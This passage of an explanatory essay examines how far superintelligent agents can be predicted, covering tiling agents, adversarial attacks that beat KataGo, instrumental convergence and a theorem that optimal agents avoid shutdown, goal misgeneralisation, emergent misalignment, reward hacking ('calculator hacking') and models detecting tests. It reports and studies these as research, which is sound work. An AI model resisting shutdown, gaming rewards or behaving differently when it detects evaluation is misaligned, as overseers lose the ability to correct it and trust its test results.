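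Researchers at MIRI therefore began with agents that act only when they can prove that an action is safe. Such an agent would like to approve its successor as follows:

1. The successor will do something only after proving that it is safe.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

This argument is attractive because it names no particular action. But if the successor uses the same system of logic as its builder, step 2 requires the builder to prove that its own logic never proves anything false. Logicians have known since the 1930s that this is impossible for any consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The builder can get round this by giving the successor a weaker logic, but then each generation's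 logic has to be weaker than the last.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named the difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. An agent design "tiles" if agents with that design approve of successors like themselves, by analogy with identical tiles covering a floor.

Later work produced partial solutions. One replaced proofs with probabilities, but Fallenstein and Soares (2014) report in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that it was subject to the "procrastination paradox". In this paradox, an agent has to press a button at some point, but it doesn't matter when. The agent trusts its successor to press the button, so it waits. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it.

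A dissenting essay, *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, argues that the problem disappears if we accept that an agent must already believe in its own logic, without proof, to use it. The agent can then extend that belief to another agent's proofs, much as people do. But the trust then no longer rests on proof, and the builder wanted proof because the case is so dangerous.

The most recent results, in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), return to agents that maximise expected benefit. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. In the simplest theorem, the agent has no reason to rewrite itself, but only because it settles its response to every possible situation in one enormous calculation, which leaves it no later decisions to trust.

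In another of their theorems, which comes closer to the goal, the agent has no reason to modify itself even though it knows only that its future choices will follow a certain rule. The theorem makes the severe assumptions that a modification can change the agent's response to only one situation and that the agent can estimate the value of its future choice as well as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it "almost a violation" of Vinge's principle. They describe the proofs as sketches and leave open how an agent with limited computing power could meet the assumptions.

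In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes the wider aim as finding out when one intelligence can trust another, including when people can trust machines. After more than ten years of this work, nobody can derive "it will do well, whatever it does" from the design of a realistic agent. The club player's confidence in the engine comes from its record of wins, and a new superintelligence would have no such record.

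### What the inference depends on

To predict the result from the agent's ability, a forecaster needs four things to be true:

- She knows the agent's goal. If someone had secretly set the engine to lose, it would lose with great skill, and her forecast would be exactly wrong.
- The domain is known and closed, so that nothing outside the rules decides the result. A driver who knows every street can still miss the flight because of a burst water main.
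- The gap in ability is large.
- No opponent is as strong as the agent. When one top engine plays another, she can predict neither the moves nor the winner.

A game between a club player and an engine meets these conditions. The first two hold in almost any board game, so board games are useful for examining how reliably the others hold.

KataGo is a freely available program that plays Go far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it, by having that program play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn from the results. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it doesn't play Go well in the normal sense. It wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo doesn't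 respond to the threat until it is too late to save the stones.

People can learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play. Even if the program were rated only 800 points above him, the Elo formula would predict about one win in a hundred games.

Here the gap in ability was much less secure than it looked. KataGo's rating was based on its results against opponents who were trying to play good Go, and nobody had yet searched for the positions it misjudges. It also wasn't efficient relative to Pelrine, who was right to think that it had blundered when it left the ring undefended.

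The weakness proved hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training KataGo on positions of this kind, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and building a Go program on a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three defences respectively, mostly with new versions of the same trick.

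How much this tells us about superintelligence is debatable. The attackers could play as often as they liked against a copy that never learned from its defeats, and an agent with broader abilities might notice that it kept losing in the same way. Still, an agent that beats normal opponents on average may have blind spots, and a forecaster who relies on that average should allow for an opponent who has had time to look for them.

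**Odds chess.** In an odds game, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. This separates ability from resources, which are equal in a normal game. In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, giving him a different small advantage each time, such as a pawn or some extra moves. They drew three games, and Komodo won the fourth.

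A knight is a much larger handicap. In 2020 Komodo played the grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights and lost the match 5–1. By the Elo formula, a score of one point in six corresponds to a deficit of about 280 points. If Komodo's normal lead over Smerdon was about 1,000 points, playing without the knight lowered its performance by roughly 1,300. Six games allow only a rough estimate, but it is of the same order as that of the grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman, who valued a knight at about 1,000 points for players of international master strength and less for weaker players.

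A few years later, developers adapted another engine, Leela Chess Zero, for odds games. In 2025 a version playing without a knight won most of a series of blitz games against Nakamura. Blitz favors the engine because people blunder more with only a few minutes on the clock, so we can infer less from this result about slow games.

The change of method is more informative than the scores. An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. Without a knight, it evaluates nearly every line as lost and has little basis for preferring lines that are difficult for a human. The adapted engine allows for mistakes, so it avoids exchanges and keeps the position complicated. It overcomes a larger handicap partly because it has a better model of the person it is playing.

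To predict a winner, a forecaster therefore has to subtract any disadvantage in resources from the agent's advantage in ability. She also has to know how well the agent exploits its particular opponents, which a rating earned against other engines doesn't measure.

### Does the world resemble a chessboard?

People who expect a superintelligence to get what it wants often argue by analogy with chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can't say how she will lose, but her failure to find the grandmaster's winning plan is no reason to think there isn't one. Likewise, they say, someone who can't imagine how a superintelligence would defeat humanity shouldn't feel reassured.

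Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* extends the argument to agents that start at a disadvantage. A superhuman Go program might beat the best human player even after giving them a two-stone head start. Similarly, a sufficiently powerful AI might turn $1,000 into control of the stock market within a month, or use a restricted communication channel to talk its way out of confinement.

On this view, most differences between chess and the world favour the more capable agent. A chess player can see every legal move open to a genius, but nobody can list all of a superintelligence's options in the world, so it is hard to set a low limit on what it could achieve.

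Critics reply that an open domain weakens the forecast as well as the defence. The grandmaster's victory is near certain because the rules define winning and players have recorded millions of games. A contest between a superintelligence and humanity has no ratings or past games, and humanity would start with a large advantage because people would own the factories, the power stations and the armies. Odds chess gives some support to both sides. Skill can make up for a missing knight, but it took an engine built for the purpose, and no amount of skill would win with a bare king.

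Another objection is that chess rewards extra skill unusually well. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that few real tasks leave as much room above human performance as chess does. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections, because much of the error comes from events that nobody can foresee. In such a task, a large gap in intelligence would produce only a small gap in results. Roulette is an extreme case, since players lose at the same average rate however intelligent they are. Chaotic processes such as the weather also limit how much extra intelligence can improve results.

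Defenders can answer that an agent doesn't have to excel at every task, because it can choose those where its advantage is greatest. A player who can't predict a roulette wheel can stop playing roulette, or buy the casino and profit from the house edge. This is a good answer to the argument about elections, but it assumes that at least one route to the goal depends mainly on skill and that nobody else can block it. We know from past games that this is true in chess, but we would have to show it separately for each goal in the wider world.

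The analogy therefore suggests that if an agent wants a certain result, has a wide lead in the abilities that decide it, and faces no equal opponent, that result is likely even though nobody can foresee the steps. The 0.9999 figure comes from the rules and records of one game, so it doesn't carry over to other cases. For the shipping planner, the forecast is fairly reliable for fuel costs, because the company has set the goal, can measure the result, and has no opponent trying to raise its fuel bill. It is much less reliable for market share, because rival companies can buy planners too.

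## What can be predicted when the agent's goal is unknown?

The club player can forecast her defeat because she knows the engine is playing to win. If she didn't know its goal, she could infer from its skill only that it would probably achieve whatever that goal was. Anyone trying to predict what a superintelligence will do before it exists has the same problem, since nobody can yet say what its goals will be.

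### Early answers to Vinge

In the 1998 comments Hanson collected in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen objected to the word "unknowable" and tried to work out what people could still predict.

Bostrom pointed out that "unpredictable" is a stronger claim than it sounds, because it means that nobody can know what will happen, not only that nobody knows now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the arrival of superintelligence go well, since no present action would have foreseeable consequences.

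He thought that a superintelligence would spread into space as a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This forecast assumes that more matter and energy help with nearly any goal, and that nothing makes the agent prefer to stay where it is. He also thought that if several independent agents competed, economics would predict some of their behaviour, though he suspected there would be only one agent. The economic forecast assumes real competition, in which agents that waste resources lose out.

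His most ambitious idea was that a forecaster could predict the future just by working out what its builders will value. A superintelligence with advanced technology could arrange the world to suit its values, so each plausible set of values defines an end state. Even if she knew their values, the forecaster might not know what the end state looks like. If the agent wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible, she still has to find out which arrangement of matter contains the most.

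Bostrom's forecast depends on the builders giving the machine the values they intend. In 1998 he thought they would fail only through "a serious mistake". He could imagine a superintelligence that turned the universe into park benches, but not why anyone would build one. By 2014 he had come to doubt that the builders would succeed. His book *Superintelligence* outlined an argument that catastrophe might be the default outcome, partly because nobody knew how to specify the right values.

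Nielsen used a lower standard for predictability, requiring only a reason to give some futures more probability than others. For example, nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but anyone who followed the campaign could give Bill Clinton a high probability of winning.

He thought the safest method was to exclude futures that physics forbids. Under special relativity, faster-than-light signals would allow messages to be sent into the past, so very probably no agent will ever send such a signal. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light years away, so nothing a superintelligence launches from Earth can reach it in under four years. The speed of light also limits how large Bostrom's sphere can be at any date.

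People can also discover limits that follow from laws they already know. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and their proof used only facts known since the 1920s. A forecaster can therefore learn more about what a superintelligence cannot do without learning anything about minds.

Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could forecast politics or the economy, which people predict badly even now. He also questioned whether a superintelligence would want to dominate. The physicist Richard Feynman, for all his intelligence, never ran for president. Humans and bacteria could each be called dominant on Earth, yet they mostly don't interfere with each other. If a superintelligence wanted things that people don't use, human life might go on much as before.

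### Different goals, similar means

Nielsen's suggestion conflicts with **instrumental convergence**, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2012. Bostrom lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

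The shipping planner shows why this is plausible. Its owners might want the lowest fuel bill, the fastest deliveries or the most cargo moved. In each case it would do better with more accurate weather data and more computing power, and it could do nothing if someone switched it off. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described an extreme case in which a machine told to prove a famous mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computers to help it.

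Bostrom paired the instrumental convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls orthogonality a crucial underpinning of the case for AI doom. On its own, orthogonality makes forecasting harder, because it means we can't infer an agent's goals from its intelligence. Instrumental convergence is supposed to restore some of the lost predictability.

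### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A goal is a reward function, which gives every state a number. An optimal agent collects as much reward as possible over time, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

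They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit when the agent is very patient.

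Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it ends up in state A for good. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it can choose B or C, and then stays there. It cares only about where it ends up. A forecaster who knows nothing else can list the six ways to rank the three endings:

| Ranking, best first | The agent goes |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | left |
| A, C, B | left |
| B, A, C | right |
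| B, C, A | right |
| C, A, B | right |
| C, B, A | right |

Swapping A with B in either ranking that sends the agent left produces a ranking that sends it right. Each left ranking is paired with a different right ranking, so there are at least as many right rankings as left ones. The two remaining rankings, which have C at the top, also send the agent right, so four rankings send it right and two send it left.

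The theorem relies on the symmetry of this swap. The right side contains a copy of everything on the left, plus something extra. The proof doesn't assume that the agent fears death or loves power, which answers the critics who think that worries about machines seeking survival or power come from imagining them as people.

The power values are consistent with the count. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, state A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With a hundred endings on the right, the junction's power would be 100/101, and the agent would go left for only one goal in 101.

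Turner and colleagues point out that shutting a machine down prevents it from reaching other states that it could usually have reached if left running. They conclude that, for most reward functions, an optimal agent that cares about its long-run average reward avoids being switched off. In Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost can reach thousands of different endings by staying alive but only one by walking into it. Most reward functions therefore favour turning away, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

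Turner and colleagues note that their theorem covers only optimal agents in a finite world that the agents can observe completely, and no real system meets these conditions. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources at other people's expense. They also give an example of an environment in which most goals are better achieved without seeking power.

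Another weakness of the count is that it depends on how the modeller divides up the endings. Suppose the agent could choose to be switched off on Monday or Tuesday. If the modeller counts these as separate endings, each side has two endings, and there is no longer a majority for going right.

### From most goals to one agent

A fact about most possible goals supports a forecast about a particular agent only if the process that gave the agent its goal was something like a random draw. Similarly, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books aren't, because writers don't choose letters at random.

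Turner and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions aren't drawn at random, since designers usually try to specify a good one. But it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't reward power-seeking.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal agents to learned ones. The key requirement is that changing a system's settings can redirect it towards other outcomes. Most settings then lead it to the larger set of outcomes, but training doesn't choose settings at random.

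In an essay of the same year, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, Turner also argued that a system trained with reward need not want reward, and may not maximise anything, because training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward. Anyone who applies a theorem about perfect reward-maximisers to a trained neural network therefore has to show first that the network resembles one.

### Gallow's test

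In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that the agent's goal is drawn at random, and asks what follows. He first distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and usually fails. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to acquire resources.

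He then imagines a superintelligence called Sia and draws her desires at random from all possible ones. For any two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more options or a series of choices, three biases appear.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single certain outcome and another leads to any of four outcomes with equal probability. To Sia, the second act is worth the average of four random numbers, so its value varies half as much as the first act's. When there are many acts to choose from, the certain act is therefore more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be small. In an example with three acts, Gallow calculates that Sia chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

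**Keeping her desires.** If Sia keeps her desires, she can later pick whichever of two prizes she prefers. If she changes them, her new desires will make her pick the first prize. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three, because two of the three outcomes depend on keeping them.

**Having more choices later.** Each day Sia can take that day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes and she can see them all in advance, the first has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so there is a nine in ten chance that she waits on the first day. This is the fork example with more branches, and Gallow and Turner agree about it.

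Researchers disagree about whether having more choices amounts to power or safety. Gallow describes a game in which an agent, Sia, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so most random desires favour playing. A bias towards having more choices is therefore different from a bias towards staying alive.

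He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to choose either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either.

In an online exchange about an earlier draft, Gallow admitted that the biases can conflict. One favours power-seeking plans because there are more of them, while another disfavours them because their results are harder to foresee. He had no idea which would be stronger.

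Gallow's results depend on letting Sia care about anything, including whether she pressed a button with her left hand. If real agents care mostly about how the world ends up, the fork is the better model, and the case for convergence gets stronger. Gallow also doubts that goals would be drawn at random. He suspects that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary, and he thinks only empirical work can settle what future systems will want.

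### How much convergence is left?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the power-seeking thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, whether a copper mine or a television network gives an agent more power depends on whether the agent wants to build things or persuade people.

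Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could get both the mine and the network doesn't need to compare them. So the thesis, though a poor guide to modestly capable systems, is more useful for predicting overwhelmingly capable ones, which worry people most.

Even the desire to keep one's goals, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible, is disputed. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. It requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, so an agent doesn't violate it by failing to pursue a goal it has dropped.

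A commenter quoted in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* grants that rationality may not require agents to preserve their goals, but says that developers will probably build agents that judge the future by their present values. People roughly do this, and current AIs seem to do it a bit too. Such an agent would resist a change of goals for the same reason that a parent would refuse a pill that removed their love for their children. If the commenter is right, the forecast that agents will preserve their goals depends on how developers build them, and someone would have to check it for each design.

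What it means to "promote" a goal is also disputed. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the convergence argument needs a definition of the term, and that neither of the two he examines supports the argument's frightening conclusions. Under one definition, anything that raises the probability of achieving a goal promotes it. But buying a port might raise the planner's chance of on-time deliveries by one in a million, and nobody would predict the purchase on that basis.

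Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a superintelligence that wants power may not want it strongly enough to destroy humanity. States seek power but don't destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other countries. One could reply that states are also restrained by the threat of retaliation and by having human leaders, and that a superintelligence might have neither restraint.

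### Easy calls and hard calls

The introduction to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". Anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot tea will melt, so the melting is an easy call. The path of each molecule is a hard call because nobody can predict it. The book claims that successful forecasting means finding the parts of the future that become easy calls "when viewed from the right angle" (quoted in Quirk, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*).

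Yudkowsky and Soares treat the date of superintelligence as a hard call, along with the methods it would use. They think the end result is easy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow modern AI systems by training and do not design them piece by piece, so a superintelligence made this way would have goals that nobody chose.
2. Very few possible goals are best served by a world full of flourishing people.
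3. A superintelligence would use the resources that people need to live, and would remove people if they got in its way.
4. People would lose the resulting contest.

They rely on the chess analogy for step 4. The page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* on the book's website says that a smarter AI is more likely to reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". This claim helps only a forecaster who knows the destination.

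Steps 1 to 3 therefore have to show that almost every destination is fatal, which is where the comparison with physics is weakest. Physicists can say that almost all paths of the molecules lead to melted ice because they know how to count the paths and ice has melted in every cup of tea so far. Nobody knows how to count the goals that training might produce, and nobody has watched a superintelligence choose one. Quirk raises a related objection that the comparison suggests the certainty of a natural law.

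The best argument for expecting a bad outcome for people when the goal is unknown doesn't depend on an exact count of possible goals. Only a small fraction of possible worlds would suit people, and developers who can't see or set a system's goals directly would have to be lucky to get one. This is a serious argument, but developers do try to produce such a world, and they can test and retrain a system many times before it becomes superintelligent. How well this works depends on how much the system's behaviour in training reveals about its goals.

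According to a review in Lawfare, the book's thesis depends on three questions it leaves open: how hard it is to align an AI with human goals, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The third question matters because people may see less capable systems go wrong first and respond, a possibility the ice cube analogy leaves out.

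The forecasters' record is another reason for doubt. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Malthus's population catastrophe, the Y2K bug, and Yudkowsky's earlier claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". But he adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right, and that everyone has a motive to disbelieve this prediction. The nanotechnology forecast also included a date, and predicting dates is a hard call by the book's own standard.

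The easy call would be sound if someone could show that training gives a superintelligence a goal that people aren't useful for achieving. Without that, the prediction depends on a doubtful assumption. The table compares this prediction with other kinds.

| Kind of prediction | Example | Support | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Nothing it launches reaches another star within four years | Well-tested physics | Present laws also hold in conditions that nobody has tested |
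| Resource seeking | It gathers energy and avoids being switched off | Instrumental convergence and the theorem of Turner and colleagues | Training produces goals for which these means are worth their cost |
| Detailed goals | It wants what its builders want | Builders choose the training | The system learns the goal they meant |
| Methods | It gets its way by persuading officials | Experience of how people and machines have acted so far | The forecaster has thought of the method it will choose |
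| Timing | Superintelligence arrives before 2030 | Past growth in computing and in AI abilities | The trends continue, and they lead to superintelligence |

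## How far does past behaviour predict behaviour in new conditions?

Developers can test a system many times before release, but they still have to guess how it will behave when its surroundings change. A **distribution shift** is a difference between the conditions in which an agent was observed or trained and those in which it now acts. A club player who has studied an engine's last thousand games faces almost no shift, because the next game follows the same rules. The shipping planner's owners would face a large one if a canal closed. Their records show what the planner ordered while the canal was open, and several quite different sets of beliefs about the world could have led it to the same orders.

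### Two internal models that fit the same records

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much records of an agent's past behaviour can reveal. They assume the agent has an internal model of cause and effect and takes whichever action does best in that model. An observer sees the agent's actions and their results, but not the model.

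An agent is **weakly predictable** in a new condition if an observer can rule out at least one action, which puts a bound on what the agent will do. It is **strongly predictable** if the observer can rule out all but one, which gives a forecast of the action itself.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients come in five equally common types. Nobody can observe a patient's type, only whether their blood pressure is lower or higher. In the records, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI has learned to prefer B. Then doctors start giving patients a second drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at the higher level. The table shows two internal models the AI might have.

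| Patient type | Blood pressure before | What worked before | With the second drug, internal model 1 | With the second drug, internal model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | higher | B | B | B |
| 2 | lower | B | neither | A |
| 3 | lower | A | B | A |
| 4 | higher | both | both | both |
| 5 | lower | neither | B | A |

In internal model 1, B works for four out of five types and A for only one. B is therefore worth 0.8 and A is worth 0.2, so the AI prescribes B. In internal model 2, B is worth 0.4 and A is worth 0.8, so the AI prescribes A. Both models fit every observation made before the second drug arrived, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will prescribe.

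Types 1 and 4 had the higher blood pressure all along, so the records show how they respond at that level, and the two models make the same predictions for them. The models differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has observed with the higher blood pressure. Data on another million patients from the same clinics wouldn't help, because it would only measure the old success rates more precisely, and the example already assumes that the observer knows those rates exactly.

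### How common must the new condition have been?

The observer knows that 40% of all patients already had the higher blood pressure, and that B worked for all of them while A worked for half. The other 60% could respond in any way. In the worst case for B, it fails all of them and A works for all of them, so B is worth 0.4 and A is worth 0.8. In the best case for B, it is worth 1.0 and A is worth 0.2. The AI's estimate of B's advantage over A therefore lies between −0.4 and +0.8. Without any records, it could lie anywhere between −1 and +1. Since the narrower range still includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

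Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues turns this comparison into a general rule. The observer can rule out an action if, and only if, the worst case for some other action is better than the best case for this one. When the rule fails, at least two internal models fit the records and favour opposite choices. If the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the rule comes down to this:

share of old cases that already met the new condition > 1 / (1 + d)

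Here d is the difference between the two actions' success rates in those cases. In the example, B worked for 100% of them and A for 50%, so d is 0.5 and the share has to exceed two thirds, but it was 40%. Even if one treatment always worked and the other never did, more than half of the old patients would need to have had the higher blood pressure. This method can therefore rule out an action only when the "new" condition was already common.

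The theorem also makes generous assumptions:

- The agent's internal model correctly predicts the effects of every action under the old conditions, which Bellot and colleagues call grounding.
- The agent always chooses the action that its model rates highest.
- The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and can measure it.
- The records cover every action, including those the agent took only while exploring.
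- The observer knows exactly what will change.

Relaxing these assumptions widens the range. If the agent's learned probabilities can be off by a total of 0.1, B's advantage could be as low as −0.55 instead of −0.4. The last assumption matters most. If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but has no idea how, no record of past behaviour lets her rule out anything.

In practice she may know part of the change. Suppose the AI moves to a hospital for older patients, and she knows that 90% of them have the higher blood pressure, but not why the share is higher or what else differs. For a patient with the higher blood pressure, B could then be at most 0.55 worse than A, but she can set no limit on how much worse A could be than B.

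Records from different conditions are more useful than extra records from the same conditions. Bellot and colleagues prove that their bounds get tighter when the agent has learned to act correctly in several environments, because its internal model has to fit all of them. It also helps if the observer knows something about causes, such as that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery among patients who are alike in some measured way.

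Greater ability would remove part of the ambiguity. A sufficiently capable AI might also have an accurate model of the new conditions. If it is trying to make patients recover, it would then prescribe whichever treatment works better with the second drug. An observer who didn't know which one that was would, like the club player, be unsure of the choice but fairly confident that patients would do about as well as the two treatments allow.

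### Goals that fit only in training

An agent can learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and the wrong behaviour afterwards. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In a 2022 paper, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

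This is **goal misgeneralisation**, in which an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in the training levels, so an observer who watched thousands of them could not have told which goal the agent was pursuing. She would have forecast the wrong result even though she was right about the agent's skill.

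Bellot and colleagues apply this to the medical example. Suppose the AI has formed its own idea of health, and when the official measurement indicates health, the AI's version agrees at least 90% of the time. B's advantage could then be as low as −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea relates to the official measurement, the range goes back to −1 to +1 and the records are useless.

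More recent cases involve language models. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built ten sets of examples that each contained one flaw in one field, such as flattering business clients or inventing medical statistics. The flaws were subtle enough for the examples to pass an automated safety check. When they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these sets, each set increased its intended flaw most but also increased others. Someone who had read only the business examples might have expected the model to flatter clients, but would have missed the other flaws. Researchers call this spread from a narrow flaw to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

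*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports another case, from ChatGPT. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The OpenAI researchers called this "calculator hacking" and classed it as reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task. These cases resemble CoinRun only loosely. We can name the two goals that training failed to separate in that game, but nobody can say as precisely what the language models learned.

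### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and to use their full pollution controls only during those tests. The test results were accurate, but they were a poor guide to the cars' emissions on the road.

Language models can often detect a test without anyone programming them to. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to sort them into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

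A system can recognise a test and still behave normally, so these figures alone don't show that the results are misleading. **Metagaming**, in which the model reasons about how people are overseeing it, is more worrying. It appeared in 62% to 76% of transcripts from tests for scheming and reward hacking, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. Williams and colleagues also found signs that metagaming affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in simulated conversations. The figures don't show how differently the model would have acted if it had believed the tests were real use.

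Being in a test is a condition, like having lower blood pressure in the medical example. If a system always detects when it is in a test and takes that into account in its decisions, none of its test results come from the condition the forecaster cares about. The share in the rule above is then zero, so she can't rule out anything from the tests alone.

### Simulating a release

One remedy is to make the test look like real use. Williams and colleagues did this with conversations that users had allowed OpenAI to use for improving its models:

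1. They sampled real conversations with the previous model and removed details that could identify users.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply.
3. An automated grader counted how many replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content that breaks the rules or deceiving users about the use of tools.
4. They used those rates as forecasts, then measured the same rates in real conversations after the release.

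This method falls under the exception to the copying argument, because the forecaster runs the agent itself. She lacks only the future inputs, so she substitutes recent conversations. The simulated conversations passed for real ones fairly well. On all three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised or reasoned about a test, they scored within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations.

The whole study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual method tests the new model on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the cases where the researchers could compare the two methods, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the usual method 54%, little better than chance.

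Predicting how often each misbehaviour would occur was harder. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. But a forecaster could do well on this measure just by knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

A tougher baseline is a forecast that rates will stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the release. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. This is of limited use to forecasters, who don't know in advance which rates will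 change that much.

The largest error was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The main cause was a mismatch between the simulated surroundings and the real ones, which included the software that generated the replies. Williams and colleagues estimate that, with perfectly realistic surroundings, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because engineers can fix such mismatches. But a difference the researchers had not noticed in time was enough to make the forecast badly wrong, even for a misbehaviour they already knew about.

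Surroundings matter even more for agents that edit files and run programs. It isn't safe to try an unreleased model on live systems, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' replies, using past records and a copy of the relevant code. A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared real and simulated work side by side and picked the simulated version as the real one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing.

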